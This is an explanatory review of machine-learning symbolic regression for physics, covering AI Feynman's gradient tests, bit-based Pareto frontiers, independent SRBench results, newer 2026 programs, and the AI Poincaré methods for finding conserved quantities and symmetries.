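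The program can combine these tests to solve longer formulas. For the rule that combines four velocities, it first found that $v_1$ and $v_2$ appear only as $(v_1+v_2)/(1+v_1v_2)$ and replaced them with one variable. It combined that variable with $v_3$ in the same way, then solved the remaining two-variable problem by brute force.

At each step there may be several ways to simplify the function, and trying every sequence of them would take exponentially long. The program compares them on a common scale and follows only the most accurate. To check a combination $h$, for instance, it moves from one data point to another with the same value of $h$ and measures how much the network's output changes. Because the program follows only one simplification at each step, its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables, but it may follow a wrong one.

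### How accurate are a network's gradients?

A network can predict a function's values well and still get its slopes wrong. The test for generalised additivity is especially sensitive to slope errors, because it takes a ratio of two slopes and then differentiates its logarithm twice more. Udrescu and colleagues used smooth nonlinear operations in the network because the common operation that replaces negative values with zero produces straight segments, which have no curvature to measure.

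Later work suggests that smoothness is not enough. *A Neural Symbolic Model for Space Physics* (2025), which also uses a trained network to split formulas, notes that the network's second derivatives tend to be noisy. In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary networks were generally too inaccurate for separability tests based on second derivatives. The tests missed real structure and reported structure that wasn't there. Ibata's team designed a different kind of network, whose second derivatives were typically hundreds of times more accurate, and combined it with a new formula search. Their program recovered all 120 equations in the Feynman database from noise-free data, including the two that the first AI Feynman had failed to recover. Because the search was also new, it is unclear how much of this came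 from better derivatives, but the result supports the strategy of splitting formulas into parts.

### Formula and error in bits

With a fixed tolerance, even the true formula fails if the data are noisier than the tolerance allows. Udrescu and Tegmark had already suggested fixing this by returning a Pareto frontier, as Eureqa did, instead of a single formula. The frontier is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both simplicity and accuracy.

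The second version measures both in bits. A formula that uses $n$ different symbols, counting both variables and operations, a total of $k$ times takes $k\log_2 n$ bits, plus the description length of any numbers in it. The kinetic energy formula $m\times v\times v/2$ uses four symbols ($m$, $v$, $\times$ and $/$) six times, which takes $6\log_2 4=12$ bits. The number 2 adds another $\log_2 3\approx1.6$, bringing the total to about 13.6 bits.

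For accuracy, the program finds the description length of the prediction error in each row and averages over the rows. An error $r$ costs

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left[1+\left(\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\right]$$

bits, where $\varepsilon=2^{-30}$, or about a billionth. An error of 0.001 costs about 20 bits, and a perfect prediction costs none.

Given data on how kinetic energy depends on mass, velocity and the speed of light, the program returned a frontier of four formulas. They include the classical $\tfrac12mv^2$ and Einstein's exact formula,

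$$mc^2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}-1\right).$$

The formula $mc^2\left(\frac{1}{\cos(v/c)}-1\right)$, which physicists don't use, falls between the classical and exact formulas for kinetic energy. At half the speed of light, the exact energy is $0.155\,mc^2$, while the cosine formula gives $0.139\,mc^2$ and the classical one $0.125\,mc^2$. A physicist who wanted an intermediate formula would probably add a $v^4$ term to the classical one, but that takes more bits to describe than the cosine formula.

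The choice of symbols therefore affects which formulas reach the frontier. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) objects more generally that changing the definition of accuracy or complexity changes which formulas lie on the frontier, and that choosing one of them requires a further rule. It proposes trying every formula up to some size and ranking them all by a single description length. This search cannot miss a good formula up to that size, but the available computing time limits how large the size can be.

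Using a frontier also changes how the program puts parts back together. The first version needed a solved formula for each part, while the second keeps a frontier of candidates for each. It combines every candidate for one part with every candidate for the next and discards the combinations that are not on the frontier. A candidate that looks slightly worse than the others because of noise can therefore be kept until the program has assembled the whole formula.

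### Outliers and early rejection

Measuring errors in bits also makes the program less sensitive to outliers. If an error grows a thousandfold, its square grows a millionfold, so one bad row can outweigh thousands of good ones in an ordinary least-squares fit. Its description length grows by only about 10 bits. Udrescu and colleagues illustrated this with the curve

$$\frac{ax^3}{e^{x/b}-1},$$

whose true constants were $a=b=1$, and some data with outliers. Least squares gave $a\approx0.89$ and $b\approx1.056$, while minimising the average description length recovered the correct values.

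The brute-force search needed a different safeguard. Most candidate formulas are obviously wrong after a few rows, and testing each one on the full table would waste time. The first version dropped a candidate as soon as its error in any single row was too large, which meant that one bad measurement could eliminate the right formula. The second version uses a statistical test. It shuffles the rows and tests the candidate on one at a time, keeping a running average $\bar d_m$ of the error in bits after $m$ rows. It compares this with the average $d_*$ and standard deviation $\sigma_*$ for the best formula so far, and rejects the candidate once

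$$\sqrt m\,\frac{\bar d_m-d_*}{\sigma_*}>10.$$

For example, suppose the best formula so far has an average error of 10 bits with a standard deviation of 2. A candidate with errors of 26 bits is rejected after two rows, while one with errors of 12 bits is rejected only after about 100, since a difference that small could be due to chance. The test assumes that errors in different rows are unrelated and vary as much for the candidate as for the current best formula. Udrescu and colleagues found that a handful of rows was usually enough.

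At the end, the program adjusts the constants in its formulas to fit the data better, then tries rounding them to zero, whole numbers or fractions. It keeps a rounded version if it belongs on the frontier. The rounding method comes from Wu and Tegmark's AI Physicist. Because a decimal has no nearest fraction, the method generates a series of increasingly accurate fractions and weighs the length of each against its error.

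Udrescu and colleagues present the frontier as a replacement for arbitrary thresholds, but some remain, such as the limit of 10 in the rejection test. They also keep a cutoff score of 0.1 for generalised additivity, which they chose because it worked well in practice.

### Results with noise

To measure the effect of these changes, Udrescu and colleagues added random noise to the outputs of the 100 Feynman equations, at levels from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$. They counted an equation as solved only if the program's top-ranked formula was exactly right, allowing an error of 0.01% in irrational constants. The program ranked its formulas on a tenth of the data, which had been held out from the search.

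AI Feynman 2.0 solved 73 of the 100 equations at the highest noise level, $10^{-1}$. The first version could tolerate at most $10^{-2}$, and did so for 39 equations. The noise that the program could tolerate rose tenfold for 47 equations, a hundredfold for 31 and a thousandfold for 14, and stayed the same for the other eight. For Newton's law of gravitation, which was among the equations most sensitive to noise in the original tests, it rose from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$.

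The two sets of noise levels may not be comparable. Udrescu and Tegmark scaled the noise to the typical size of each equation's output, while Udrescu and colleagues give the standard deviation of their noise only as a power of ten. If they did not rescale it, a noise level of 0.1 would be only 0.2% of the output for an equation whose values are around 50, and part of the improvement would come from the change of scale. Noise also remained a problem in later tests. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* that the share of AI Feynman's formulas that still predicted well far outside the original data fell from 69% to 33% with 1% noise.

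### Results on new equations

Udrescu and colleagues also chose 12 new equations with the kinds of structure that the gradient tests detect, including the velocity rules and formulas for electrical circuits. They chose all 12 before testing any of them. With a limit of two hours per equation, the second version solved all 12 and the first solved five. This is good evidence that the new tests work as intended, but weaker evidence of how often such structure occurs in equations that weren't chosen for having it.

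They then returned to 17 equations that the first version had failed to solve, and the second version solved four. All four contain awkward constants, as in

$$\beta=213.80940889\left(1-e^{-0.54723748542\,\alpha}\right).$$

The first version could not adjust constants inside a formula. The second approximated them as fractions, then refined the values by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks.

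The table gives the share of problems that each program solved, as Udrescu and colleagues report it.

| Test set | Eureqa | AI Feynman | AI Feynman 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Feynman equations | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 harder physics equations | 15% | 85% | 90% |
| 12 equations with modular structure | 42% | 42% | 100% |
| 10 probability distributions | 60% | 70% | 80% |

The 85% conflicts with the 90% in the original paper. If the original figure is right, the second version made no progress on this set. That fits the other results, since the four newly solved equations include neither of the two physics equations that the first version missed. The gradient tests therefore added little on clean data from physics textbooks. The second version tolerated more noise and did better on equations with more elaborate structure.

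Wang and colleagues saw a similarly small effect when they added a splitting step to a different kind of program, a network that outputs a formula directly from the data. The step used second derivatives to test for separability, and it raised the share of formulas that predicted well far outside the data from 57% to 60%.

### Formulas for probability distributions

Some data have no output column. For example, a physicist might record an electron's position in thousands of measurements and want a formula for the probability of finding it at each place. The first version of AI Feynman could not handle this problem because it needed a value of the function for every row.

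Udrescu and colleagues obtained the density values with a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible map from the data to a standard bell curve, whose density is known everywhere. To get the density of the data at a point $x$, the program takes the bell curve's density at the matching point and multiplies it by the factor by which the map stretches space around $x$. This factor is needed because points that the map spreads out were closer together in the data. Training took about 20 minutes on one processor, and then the usual formula search could begin.

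The program recovered eight of ten distributions, using between 100 and 100,000 samples for each. A simple exponential peak took 100 samples, the lowest-energy state of the hydrogen atom took 1,000, and a two-dimensional quantum oscillator took 100,000. Eureqa solved six of the ten and the first version of AI Feynman solved seven, so the improved search accounts for only a small part of the success.

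Both failures were hydrogen states whose density depends on an angle through $\cos^2\theta$. In the case Udrescu and colleagues analyse, the program selected $\cos(\cos\theta)$ instead. Once constants are adjusted, the two functions differ by at most about 0.02 over the range of the data, and the flow was not accurate enough to distinguish them. The program had a symbol for cosine but none for squaring, so $\cos(\cos\theta)$ was also the shorter expression.

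### What it still could not solve

The most stubborn failures were long formulas in a single variable. One test equation was

$$\alpha^3e^{-\alpha}\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha\left[\cos\alpha\,(\sin\alpha)^2-1\right](\beta-5).$$

The program correctly separated the part in $\beta$ from the part in $\alpha$, but could not solve the part in $\alpha$. Separability and symmetry are relationships between variables, so they cannot help when there is only one. The gradient's direction does not help either, because with one variable it can only be up or down. Even with better networks and cleaner data, the program would have to fall back on brute force, which was too slow for a formula this long.

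Other failures were easier to fix. In

$$22-4.2\,[\cos\alpha-\tan\beta]\,\frac{\tanh\gamma}{\sin\chi},$$

the program managed to isolate $\gamma$ but didn't recognise $\tanh\gamma$, because its alphabet had no symbol for the hyperbolic tangent. It would have had to build the function from exponentials, and Udrescu and colleagues allowed only a minute for each brute-force search. A longer search or one extra symbol would have been enough.

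A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Udrescu and colleagues' paper, recommended accepting it and praised its use of gradients, but found the system complicated, slow and full of rules of thumb. The reviewer doubted that it would work with only tens of data points. Udrescu and colleagues argue that a network that has fitted noise will usually obscure a function's structure, so the program will find no formula rather than a false one. This would make false discoveries less likely, but small, noisy data sets may yield nothing. The reviewer was also concerned that the test equations came from published work, where formulas are usually already in the coordinates that make them simple.

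## Does AI Feynman hold up when others test it?

Udrescu and Tegmark wrote AI Feynman's main test themselves and adjusted the program to do well on it. SRBench, a public collection of problems, programs and scoring code for symbolic regression, provided a more independent test. La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues used it to compare 14 formula-search programs on 252 problems in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021). Several of these researchers had written programs in the comparison, but none had worked on AI Feynman.

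The researchers knew the true formula for 130 of the problems. Of these, 116 came from the Feynman database and 14 came from seven systems that change over time, such as predators and their prey, with two equations for each system. The remaining 122 problems were tables of real or simulated data, including health and business records. On these, SRBench measures how well a program predicts and how complex its formula is.

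SRBench counts a formula as an exact recovery if it differs from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor. If the true formula is $\tfrac12mv^2$, then $mv^2$ and $\tfrac12mv^2+3$ both pass, but $\tfrac12mv^{2.01}$ fails, however well it fits the data. This is slightly more lenient than Udrescu and Tegmark's rule, which required the difference between the two formulas to be zero.

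### Results on clean and noisy data

AI Feynman did best on the noise-free Feynman problems, where it recovered 55.8% of the formulas. It recovered 53% of the formulas across all 130 problems with known formulas, about twice the 27% recovered by the runner-up, an evolutionary program called GP-GOMEA. On the 14 equations for changing systems, its results did not differ significantly from those of the other programs.

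AI Feynman lost its lead when the data contained noise. La Cava and colleagues added random errors to each output, in proportion to the output's typical size. In the SRBench results that Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan (2026) quote in *Vitrify Exact Learning*, AI Feynman's recovery rate on the Feynman problems fell to 33.1% with 0.1% errors, 13.0% with 1% errors and 0.7% with 10% errors. With 10% errors, four other programs recovered more formulas. Two of them use the published algorithms behind Eureqa, which AI Feynman had beaten in its authors' tests. La Cava and colleagues used these open versions because Eureqa's own code is secret and testers cannot control how much computing it uses.

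On the 122 problems without a known formula, AI Feynman's predictions were the least accurate of the 21 methods tested, which included seven standard machine-learning methods, among them ordinary linear regression. La Cava and colleagues suggest that few of these problems have the symmetries and other physical structure that the program looks for. This explanation fits the program's weaker results on the arbitrary formulas in Udrescu and Tegmark's own tests.

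### Why the authors' scores were higher

Udrescu and colleagues reported that AI Feynman 2.0 solved all 100 of the main Feynman equations and 90% of the 20 harder ones. SRBench tested the same version and allowed up to eight hours on one processor core, compared with two hours in the original tests, so the program was neither out of date nor short of time.

Unlike the original tests, SRBench did not use units to simplify the equations. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because the first version still solved 93 of the 100 main equations without units. But without units, the program has to rely more on its neural network, and SRBench gave it at most 10,000 rows per problem to train that network, compared with 100,000 in AI Feynman's standard tables.

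The settings also differed. La Cava and colleagues tried six combinations on the problems without known formulas, then used the most frequent winner on all the physics problems. Three of the six allowed up to 4,000 rounds of network training and one minute for each brute-force search, while the other three allowed only 400 rounds but ten minutes. Udrescu and Tegmark, by contrast, had tuned their settings on the Feynman equations. SRBench also ran every problem ten times, with different random splits of the data, so its score depends on how reliably a program finds a formula.

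SRBench may have scored some of AI Feynman's correct answers as wrong. It uses a computer algebra program to compare formulas, and La Cava and colleagues warn that this program can miss a match because it does not always simplify fully. Irwin and colleagues saw this when they tested their own program. It recovered 74.1% of the Feynman problems by SRBench's rule, but 90.8% of its answers agreed with the true values to within a billionth. The algebra program had failed to simplify some square roots and exact constants.

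La Cava and colleagues did not change these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each matters. The gap is much wider with noise. At a noise level of 0.1, Udrescu and colleagues reported solving 73 of 100 equations, but AI Feynman solved 0.7% in SRBench. This may be partly because La Cava and colleagues scaled the noise to each equation's output, which Udrescu and colleagues may not have done.

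### A close fit can still be the wrong formula

Many researchers report a more forgiving score than exact recovery, based on

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is a true value, $\hat y_i$ the formula's prediction and $\bar y$ the average of the true values. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A common pass mark is 0.999, which allows a typical error of about 3% of the output's standard deviation.

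Which program ranks best depends on how the programs are scored. An evolutionary program called Operon made the most accurate predictions on the problems without known formulas, and its formulas for the physics problems often fitted the data almost perfectly. But La Cava and colleagues found that it rarely recovered the true formula.

The difference matters most outside the range of the original data. Irwin and colleagues gave seven programs 1,101 values of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics that no finite combination of sines, exponentials and logarithms can express. Six found formulas that matched the data to within 3.4%. When Irwin's team extended the range by half its width, all seven formulas had errors of between 27% and 167%. In a larger test with 389 noise-free tables, the evolutionary program PySR found 239 formulas that stayed accurate beyond the data and 42 that fitted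 the data but failed beyond it.

$R^2$ is also a poor guide to whether a formula looks right to a scientist. Matsubara and colleagues asked 23 people who had or were pursuing doctorates to rate how closely various formulas resembled the true ones. The ratings had almost no correlation with $R^2$ (0.005). They correlated more strongly (−0.416) with a measure based on how many symbols must change to turn one formula into the other. The correlation is negative because fewer changes mean a closer match.

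### Realistic numbers make the problems harder

Matsubara and colleagues also objected to the unrealistic values in the Feynman data, and remade all 120 problems. They gave constants such as the speed of light their real values, had most variables cover a hundredfold range typical of an experiment, and used integers for quantities that come in whole numbers.

In tests by Matsubara and colleagues, AI Feynman recovered the formula for 9 of the 30 easiest problems, 1 of the 40 medium ones and 1 of the 50 hardest, or 9% overall. PySR did best, with 27%. Each program could run for up to 24 hours per problem and try up to 100 combinations of settings, so a lack of tuning doesn't explain the low scores.

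Wide ranges of values had already caused one of AI Feynman's two failures on the original equations, and very small values could cause another problem. In the remade data for the energy of a tiny magnet, $U=-\mu B\cos\theta$, no output is larger than about $10^{-24}$. AI Feynman 2.0 barely penalizes errors far below a billionth, so a formula that always gives zero would look perfect unless someone rescaled the data first.

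Matsubara and colleagues then added one to three columns of irrelevant numbers to each table. AI Feynman recovered none of the 120 formulas, and PySR recovered eight. This test may be harsher than a real experiment, because the irrelevant columns could have values anywhere from $10^{-33}$ to $10^{33}$. Still, a program meant for discovery has to ignore useless measurements. Half of AI Feynman's formulas for the easy problems included at least one irrelevant variable.

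### The 2025 edition of SRBench

*Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original SRBench problem set with a smaller, more varied one that omits the Feynman equations. Half of its 24 data sets come from the original problems without known formulas, and the other half pair a known scientific relationship with real measurements or noisy simulated ones. Each of 25 programs runs 30 times on every data set.

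AI Feynman is not among the 25 programs. According to the SRBench website, the list includes all 14 original programs, but AI Feynman is missing from the site's table too. One program on the list, uDSR, combines several search methods and uses AI Feynman's way of splitting a problem into simpler ones. In Matsubara and colleagues' tests, uDSR recovered 24 of the 120 remade formulas, compared with AI Feynman's 11.

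### The scores of 2026

Researchers still use the Feynman equations to test new programs. The table compares results from 2026 with AI Feynman's from 2021. The makers of each newer program tested it themselves, except for Flash-ANSR, which the makers of RASR tested.

| Program | Tested by | Measure | No noise | 0.1% noise | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman 2.0 | La Cava and colleagues | exact recovery | 55.8% | 33.1% | 13.0% | 0.7% |
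| NestyNet-SR | Ibata and colleagues | exact recovery* | 100% | 91.7% | 74.2% | 51.7% |
| InsightSR | Ling, Cun and Chen | exact recovery | 95% | – | – | – |
| Vitrify Exact Learning | Irwin and colleagues | exact recovery | 74.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Flash-ANSR | Otte, Franke and Hutter | $R^2>0.999$ | 89.5% | – | – | 70.5% |
| RASR | Otte, Franke and Hutter | $R^2>0.999$ | 78.9% | – | – | 72.5% |

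*On noisy data, a formula passes if it has the right form and would match the true formula after its constants are refitted to clean data.

NestyNet-SR, the program that splits formulas using a network with unusually accurate derivatives, scored the 100%. Ibata and colleagues gave it the units of every variable, which SRBench did not give AI Feynman. A fairer comparison is with Udrescu and Tegmark's own test, where AI Feynman had units and solved 118 of the same 120 equations. The improvement on clean data is therefore small. The improvement on noisy data is much larger, even allowing for the looser rule, but it also required more data and five to eight times as much computing, because the program was run extra times to propose and check formulas on separate samples.

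Vitrify Exact Learning, a commercial program, assumes instead that the data obey a differential equation. It looks for that equation, tries to make the coefficients exact, and then solves it. This works very well on clean data and hardly at all on noisy data. Irwin and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the program, recommend it for results calculated to many digits, and ordinary symbolic regression for measurements. They also note that they knew the published test problems when they wrote the part that handles several variables.

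The last two programs in the table are neural networks trained on millions of artificial examples to produce a formula from a dataset. Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026), in *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-Training Alignment*, point out that Flash-ANSR's training data resemble the Feynman tables. They trained their own network, RASR, on more realistic tables with noise and irrelevant columns. RASR scored lower than Flash-ANSR on clean Feynman data but lost much less accuracy when they added noise. On the 2025 edition's problems without known formulas, it had the best average rank of 28 methods. The two networks' Feynman scores measure close fits, so they can't be compared directly with the exact recovery rates above them.

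### When a language model already knows the formula

*InsightSR* (Ling, Cun and Chen, 2026) adds a large language model to PySR. The model takes a description of each problem and suggests possible equation forms, along with new columns such as powers of the variables. PySR then searches for a formula, the model reviews the results, and the cycle repeats.

The language model may have memorized the answers. The Feynman equations come from one of the best-known physics textbooks, so they probably appear many times in its training data. If a problem mentions a rest mass, a speed and the speed of light, the model may produce $m_0/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$ without using any of the problem's data. Its help could still be useful to a physicist, but a 95% score on these equations does not show that the program could find an unknown law. Similarly, Matsubara and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their comparison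 because their test used well-known laws and nobody outside OpenAI knew what the model's training data included.

LLM-SRBench, which Shojaee and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to make memory less useful. One part of it, LSR-Transform, rearranges familiar physics equations into less familiar forms, for example by solving for a different variable. The other part, LSR-Synth, adds invented terms to known ones in problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. One of its formulas is

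$$-kA^2+\frac{k_zA^2}{\beta A^4+1},$$

where $A$ changes with time. The first term is a textbook rate for a chemical reaction, but the second is not, so a program has to find it from the data.

Ling and colleagues report that InsightSR solved 80.18% of the LSR-Transform problems, compared with 50.45% for the best earlier program. A problem counted as solved if the formula's predictions were within 10% of the true value on every test row. This is a demanding test of prediction, but a formula can pass it without being the correct one.

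Rearranging an equation only partly guards against memorization, since a model that has memorized the original can derive the new form. Adding invented terms is a better safeguard. InsightSR solved 92.00% of the problems with invented terms in materials science, 66.67% in chemistry, 50.00% in biology and 40.91% in physics. The lower scores in three of the four subjects are consistent with memorization having helped on the rearranged equations, although the invented problems may also be harder for other reasons.

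### Trials on astronomical data

Real data from astronomy are often scarce. The 2025 edition of SRBench includes six rows of Kepler's figures for the planets and 32 rows of Edwin Hubble's measurements of galaxies. Data sets this small are a problem for a program that must first train an accurate neural network. Irwin and colleagues found that their program returned no formula for any of the edition's observational data sets. Aldeia and colleagues also describe a comparison in which Thing and Koksbang ran 12 programs on 28 problems from cosmology and particle astrophysics, and most of the programs did poorly.

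In the 2025 lunar study, AI Feynman recovered a first approximation to the equation of the centre, which describes how far the Moon runs ahead of or behind steady circular motion. But the researchers first had to choose suitable coordinates, prepare the data accordingly and restrict the formulas the program could try. Kepler had to make similar choices before he could see that the orbit of Mars was an ellipse, and they were a large part of the discovery.

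Ibata and colleagues tested NestyNet-SR on the rotation of galaxies. The speed at which gas and stars circle a galaxy reveals their acceleration at each distance from its centre. Astronomers already knew that this acceleration closely follows the gravitational pull of the visible matter. Ibata's team gave the program the pulls of the gas and the stars separately, to see whether it would combine them correctly. The pull of the stars is uncertain because astronomers don't know exactly how much mass goes with a given amount of starlight.

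This took a good deal of preparation. The team converted speeds into accelerations and selected 48 galaxies with regular rotation, small measurement errors and no central bulge. They also specified the form of the answer,

$$g_{\rm observed}=F(g_{\rm gas}+\Upsilon g_{\rm stars}),$$

which left the program to find the number $\Upsilon$ and the function $F$. It estimated $\Upsilon$ at $0.56\pm0.14$, in line with the value of about 0.5 that astronomers expect from models of starlight. A separate formula search, which did not have this template, also favoured adding the two pulls, with the stars multiplied by a third or a half.

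Combining the pulls made predictions much more accurate. A curve based on the combined pull predicted accelerations in 14 held-back galaxies with a typical error of about 35%, while a network that used the two pulls separately was typically off by a factor of more than four. The team could not determine the formula for $F$ from the data, because five candidate formulas predicted the held-back galaxies about equally well.

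The program's symmetry test did not find the combination in the real data. To find out why, Ibata and colleagues replaced the observed accelerations with artificial ones that followed a known combination exactly, and the test found it. When they added roughly 30% scatter, about as much as the real measurements have, the test could no longer detect the combination.

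## Can trained networks reveal symmetries and conserved quantities?

AI Feynman tests for symmetry to shorten its search for a formula, but symmetries and conserved quantities are useful even without one. Someone who knows that a satellite's energy stays constant can rule out most of its possible paths without calculating the actual one. Emmy Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of a system's Lagrangian, a function from which physicists derive the equations of motion, gives a conserved quantity. For example, if the laws governing the system do not change over time, its energy is conserved.

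### Counting conserved quantities

*AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2020) describes a program that counts a system's conserved quantities from a record of its motion, without being given its equations.

The count comes from geometry. The numbers that specify a system at one moment, such as its positions and velocities, can serve as the coordinates of a point in a "state space". As the system moves, the point traces a path. If energy has to stay at its starting value, the point can reach only the states with that energy, and these form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. Every further independent conserved quantity removes another dimension. Provided that the path eventually comes close to every point it is allowed to reach, the number of conserved quantities is

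$$n=N-d,$$

where $N$ is the dimension of the state space and $d$ is the dimension of the surface that the path fills.

A weight bouncing on a spring has one position and one velocity, so $N=2$. Its path in state space is an ellipse, which is a curve, so $d=1$ and $n=2-1=1$. The conserved quantity is energy. A planet orbiting in a plane has two position coordinates and two velocities, so $N=4$. It repeats the same orbit, so its path is also a closed curve, and $n=4-1=3$. The three conserved quantities are its energy, angular momentum and the direction of its orbit's long axis.

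The program estimates $d$ from a finite set of points on a curved surface. It first rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. Then it adds random noise of size $L$ to the points and trains a network to move them back. The network can't tell from a noisy point how far the noise moved it along the surface, so it learns to move the point to the nearest part of the surface. After training, the program takes one starting point and repeatedly adds noise and applies the network. The resulting points spread out along the surface but not away from it. The program measures how much they vary in each direction and counts one conserved quantity for each direction in which the variation is less than a tenth of the average.

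For the spring, rescaling turns the ellipse into a circle. With a small $L$, the points form a short, nearly straight arc, so one direction is missing and the count is 1. If $L$ is as large as the circle, the points spread all the way around it and no direction is missing. The same happens if $L$ is smaller than the errors in the data, because at that scale the errors scatter the points in every direction. In Liu and Tegmark's tests, values of $L$ around 0.1 worked.

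Liu and Tegmark simulated a spring, a planet, a double pendulum, a charged particle in a magnetic trap and three bodies attracting one another by gravity. The program counted the conserved quantities correctly for all five systems from each of 100 random starting points. They then used AI Feynman to look for formulas. It found 10 of 13, allowing errors of up to 3% in the coefficients. It missed the formulas for the direction of the planet's orbit, the energy of the three bodies and the energy of the double pendulum in large swings.

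### Where the count goes wrong

Chaos did not defeat the program. A double pendulum with a lot of energy swings chaotically, which carries it over the whole surface that its energy allows, and the program correctly counted one conserved quantity. (It also counted one when the pendulum moved regularly, so the count cannot be used to detect chaos.)

The program has more trouble with paths that do not fill the surface. When Liu and Tegmark released both arms of the pendulum at about 65°, it settled into a repeating orbit and the count rose to 3. For very small swings the count was 2, because the pendulum then has two independent ways of swinging that exchange almost no energy. Liu and Tegmark rightly present these changes as discoveries about the pendulum, but someone with a single recording could not tell whether a count of 3 reflected the pendulum's laws or just the angle of release.

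Friction causes a similar problem. A pendulum with friction spirals to rest, and a wave that travels in one direction never returns, so neither fills a surface as the method assumes. Noise also limits the method, because it sets the smallest usable value of $L$ while the curvature of the surface sets the largest. With enough noise, no value works. In the three-body data, Liu and Tegmark could still detect the four simplest conserved quantities, which are linear in the coordinates, with noise up to about 0.01 in the simulation's units.

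Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark (2022), in *AI Poincaré 2.0*, avoid the problem of unfilled surfaces by starting from the equations of motion. If a state $z$ changes at the rate $f(z)$, a function $H(z)$ stays constant exactly when

$$\nabla H\cdot f=0,$$

which means that the gradient of $H$ is at right angles to the motion. For a spring with suitable units, $f=(p,-x)$, where $x$ is position and $p$ is momentum. The energy $\tfrac12(x^2+p^2)$ has the gradient $(x,p)$, and $xp-px=0$. The program trains several networks together to satisfy this condition, with a penalty if their gradients point the same way, and then counts how many of the gradients are independent. It can handle friction and travelling waves, but only if the user already knows the equations, which the first version did not require.

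The new version also works better in many dimensions. The three-body problem in a plane has a 12-dimensional state space. When Liu and colleagues put no restrictions on the networks, the first version's method of estimating dimension gave 12 conserved quantities, which would leave the bodies unable to move. Counting independent gradients gave 11, which is technically correct because a system like this always has one fewer locally constant quantity than it has dimensions. Most of these quantities are too complicated to be useful. Physicists usually want sums of simple terms, and when Liu and colleagues built that requirement into the networks, the count fell to four: energy, angular momentum and two components of momentum.

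Two other versions of the problem gave different numbers. The first program had counted six conserved quantities because the centre of mass was at rest in its data, which made the centre's position constant too. The second program counted five when the masses were in the ratio 400:20:1, because some quantities were very nearly constant. A user therefore has to decide what qualifies as a conserved quantity before interpreting the count.

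The program surprised its makers once, when it found three conserved quantities, one more than Liu expected, for an oscillator that vibrates twice as fast in one direction as in the other. The third does exist, although few physicists know about it. If the ratio of the two frequencies is irrational, however, the third quantity is discontinuous everywhere, and a network cannot represent it because networks tend to learn smooth functions. A separate brute-force search found formulas for 16 of the 20 conserved quantities in the study.

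More recent work suggests that it is hard to learn a particular conserved quantity from trajectories alone. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to output a number that changed little from one moment to the next but differed between trajectories. The squared correlation between this number and the true energy was 0.71 for a projectile and below 0.001 for a pendulum and a spring. Every conserved quantity of a pendulum or a spring is a function of its energy, so the network's output either was not constant or depended on energy in a convoluted way. When the team also trained the network to match the true energy at the start of each trajectory, the squared correlation rose above 0.99 for all three systems, but this method requires knowing the energy beforehand.

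Bukowski and colleagues also trained a simulator that predicted motion accurately, but the energy in its predicted trajectories varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true ones. These ratios exaggerate the error because the true variation is almost zero. For the pendulum, the energy typically deviated by 0.023, while the energies in the data span about 14 units. Accurate predictions do not guarantee exact conservation, and whether such a network uses a conserved quantity internally is a separate question.

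AI Poincaré does not address that question. It uses its network to find the shape of the data, and the conserved quantities it counts are properties of the recorded motion.

### Finding coordinates that make a symmetry visible

AI Feynman can miss a symmetry if the data are in unhelpful coordinates. In *Machine-learning hidden symmetries*, Liu and Tegmark (2021) train a network to find better coordinates.

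The user gives the method a known set of equations, or a known description of space and time, and a symmetry to look for. The method writes the symmetry as a condition on rates of change. For example, if a quantity $T$ stays the same when everything moves along the direction $z_1$, then $\partial T/\partial z_1=0$. The network outputs new coordinates, the program uses standard calculus to rewrite $T$ in them, and training adjusts the network to bring the left side of the condition as close to zero as possible. If the average violation falls below 0.001, the program counts the symmetry as found and uses AI Feynman to look for a formula for the new coordinates.

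The most striking test concerns a black hole that does not rotate. Karl Schwarzschild's description of the space and time around it contains a term that becomes infinite at the horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. According to Liu and Tegmark, physicists took 17 years to establish that the infinity comes from the choice of coordinates. A different way of measuring time removes it:

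$$t'=t+2M\left[2u+\ln\frac{u-1}{u+1}\right],\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{r}{2M}},$$

where $M$ is the mass of the black hole and $r$ is the distance from its centre, in units where the speed of light and the gravitational constant are 1. At any one moment of the new time $t'$, space is flat and looks the same everywhere, which is the hidden symmetry. The black hole's gravity then appears as a flow of space towards the centre, at the speed an object would need to escape.

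The network found this change of coordinates numerically, and AI Feynman turned it into the formula. Liu and Tegmark gave the program a lot of help. They supplied Schwarzschild's description, told the program to look for a symmetry under shifts in space, and used the known rotational symmetry to let the network change only $r$ and $t$. The program could search only for symmetries that the user had listed. In another test, it correctly recognised one model of an expanding universe as ordinary empty space in different coordinates, but it did not find the symmetry being tested in two models with different curvature, where the violation stayed above 0.001. Altogether it found the hidden symmetries in all six systems that Liu and Tegmark tried, although they had created three of these by scrambling the coordinates of simple systems.

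These are symmetries of equations that the user already has, so the network only searches for coordinates. *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (2023) does not need a list, because it simultaneously learns new coordinates and the matrices that generate the symmetry from data. It still assumes that the symmetry acts linearly in the new coordinates.

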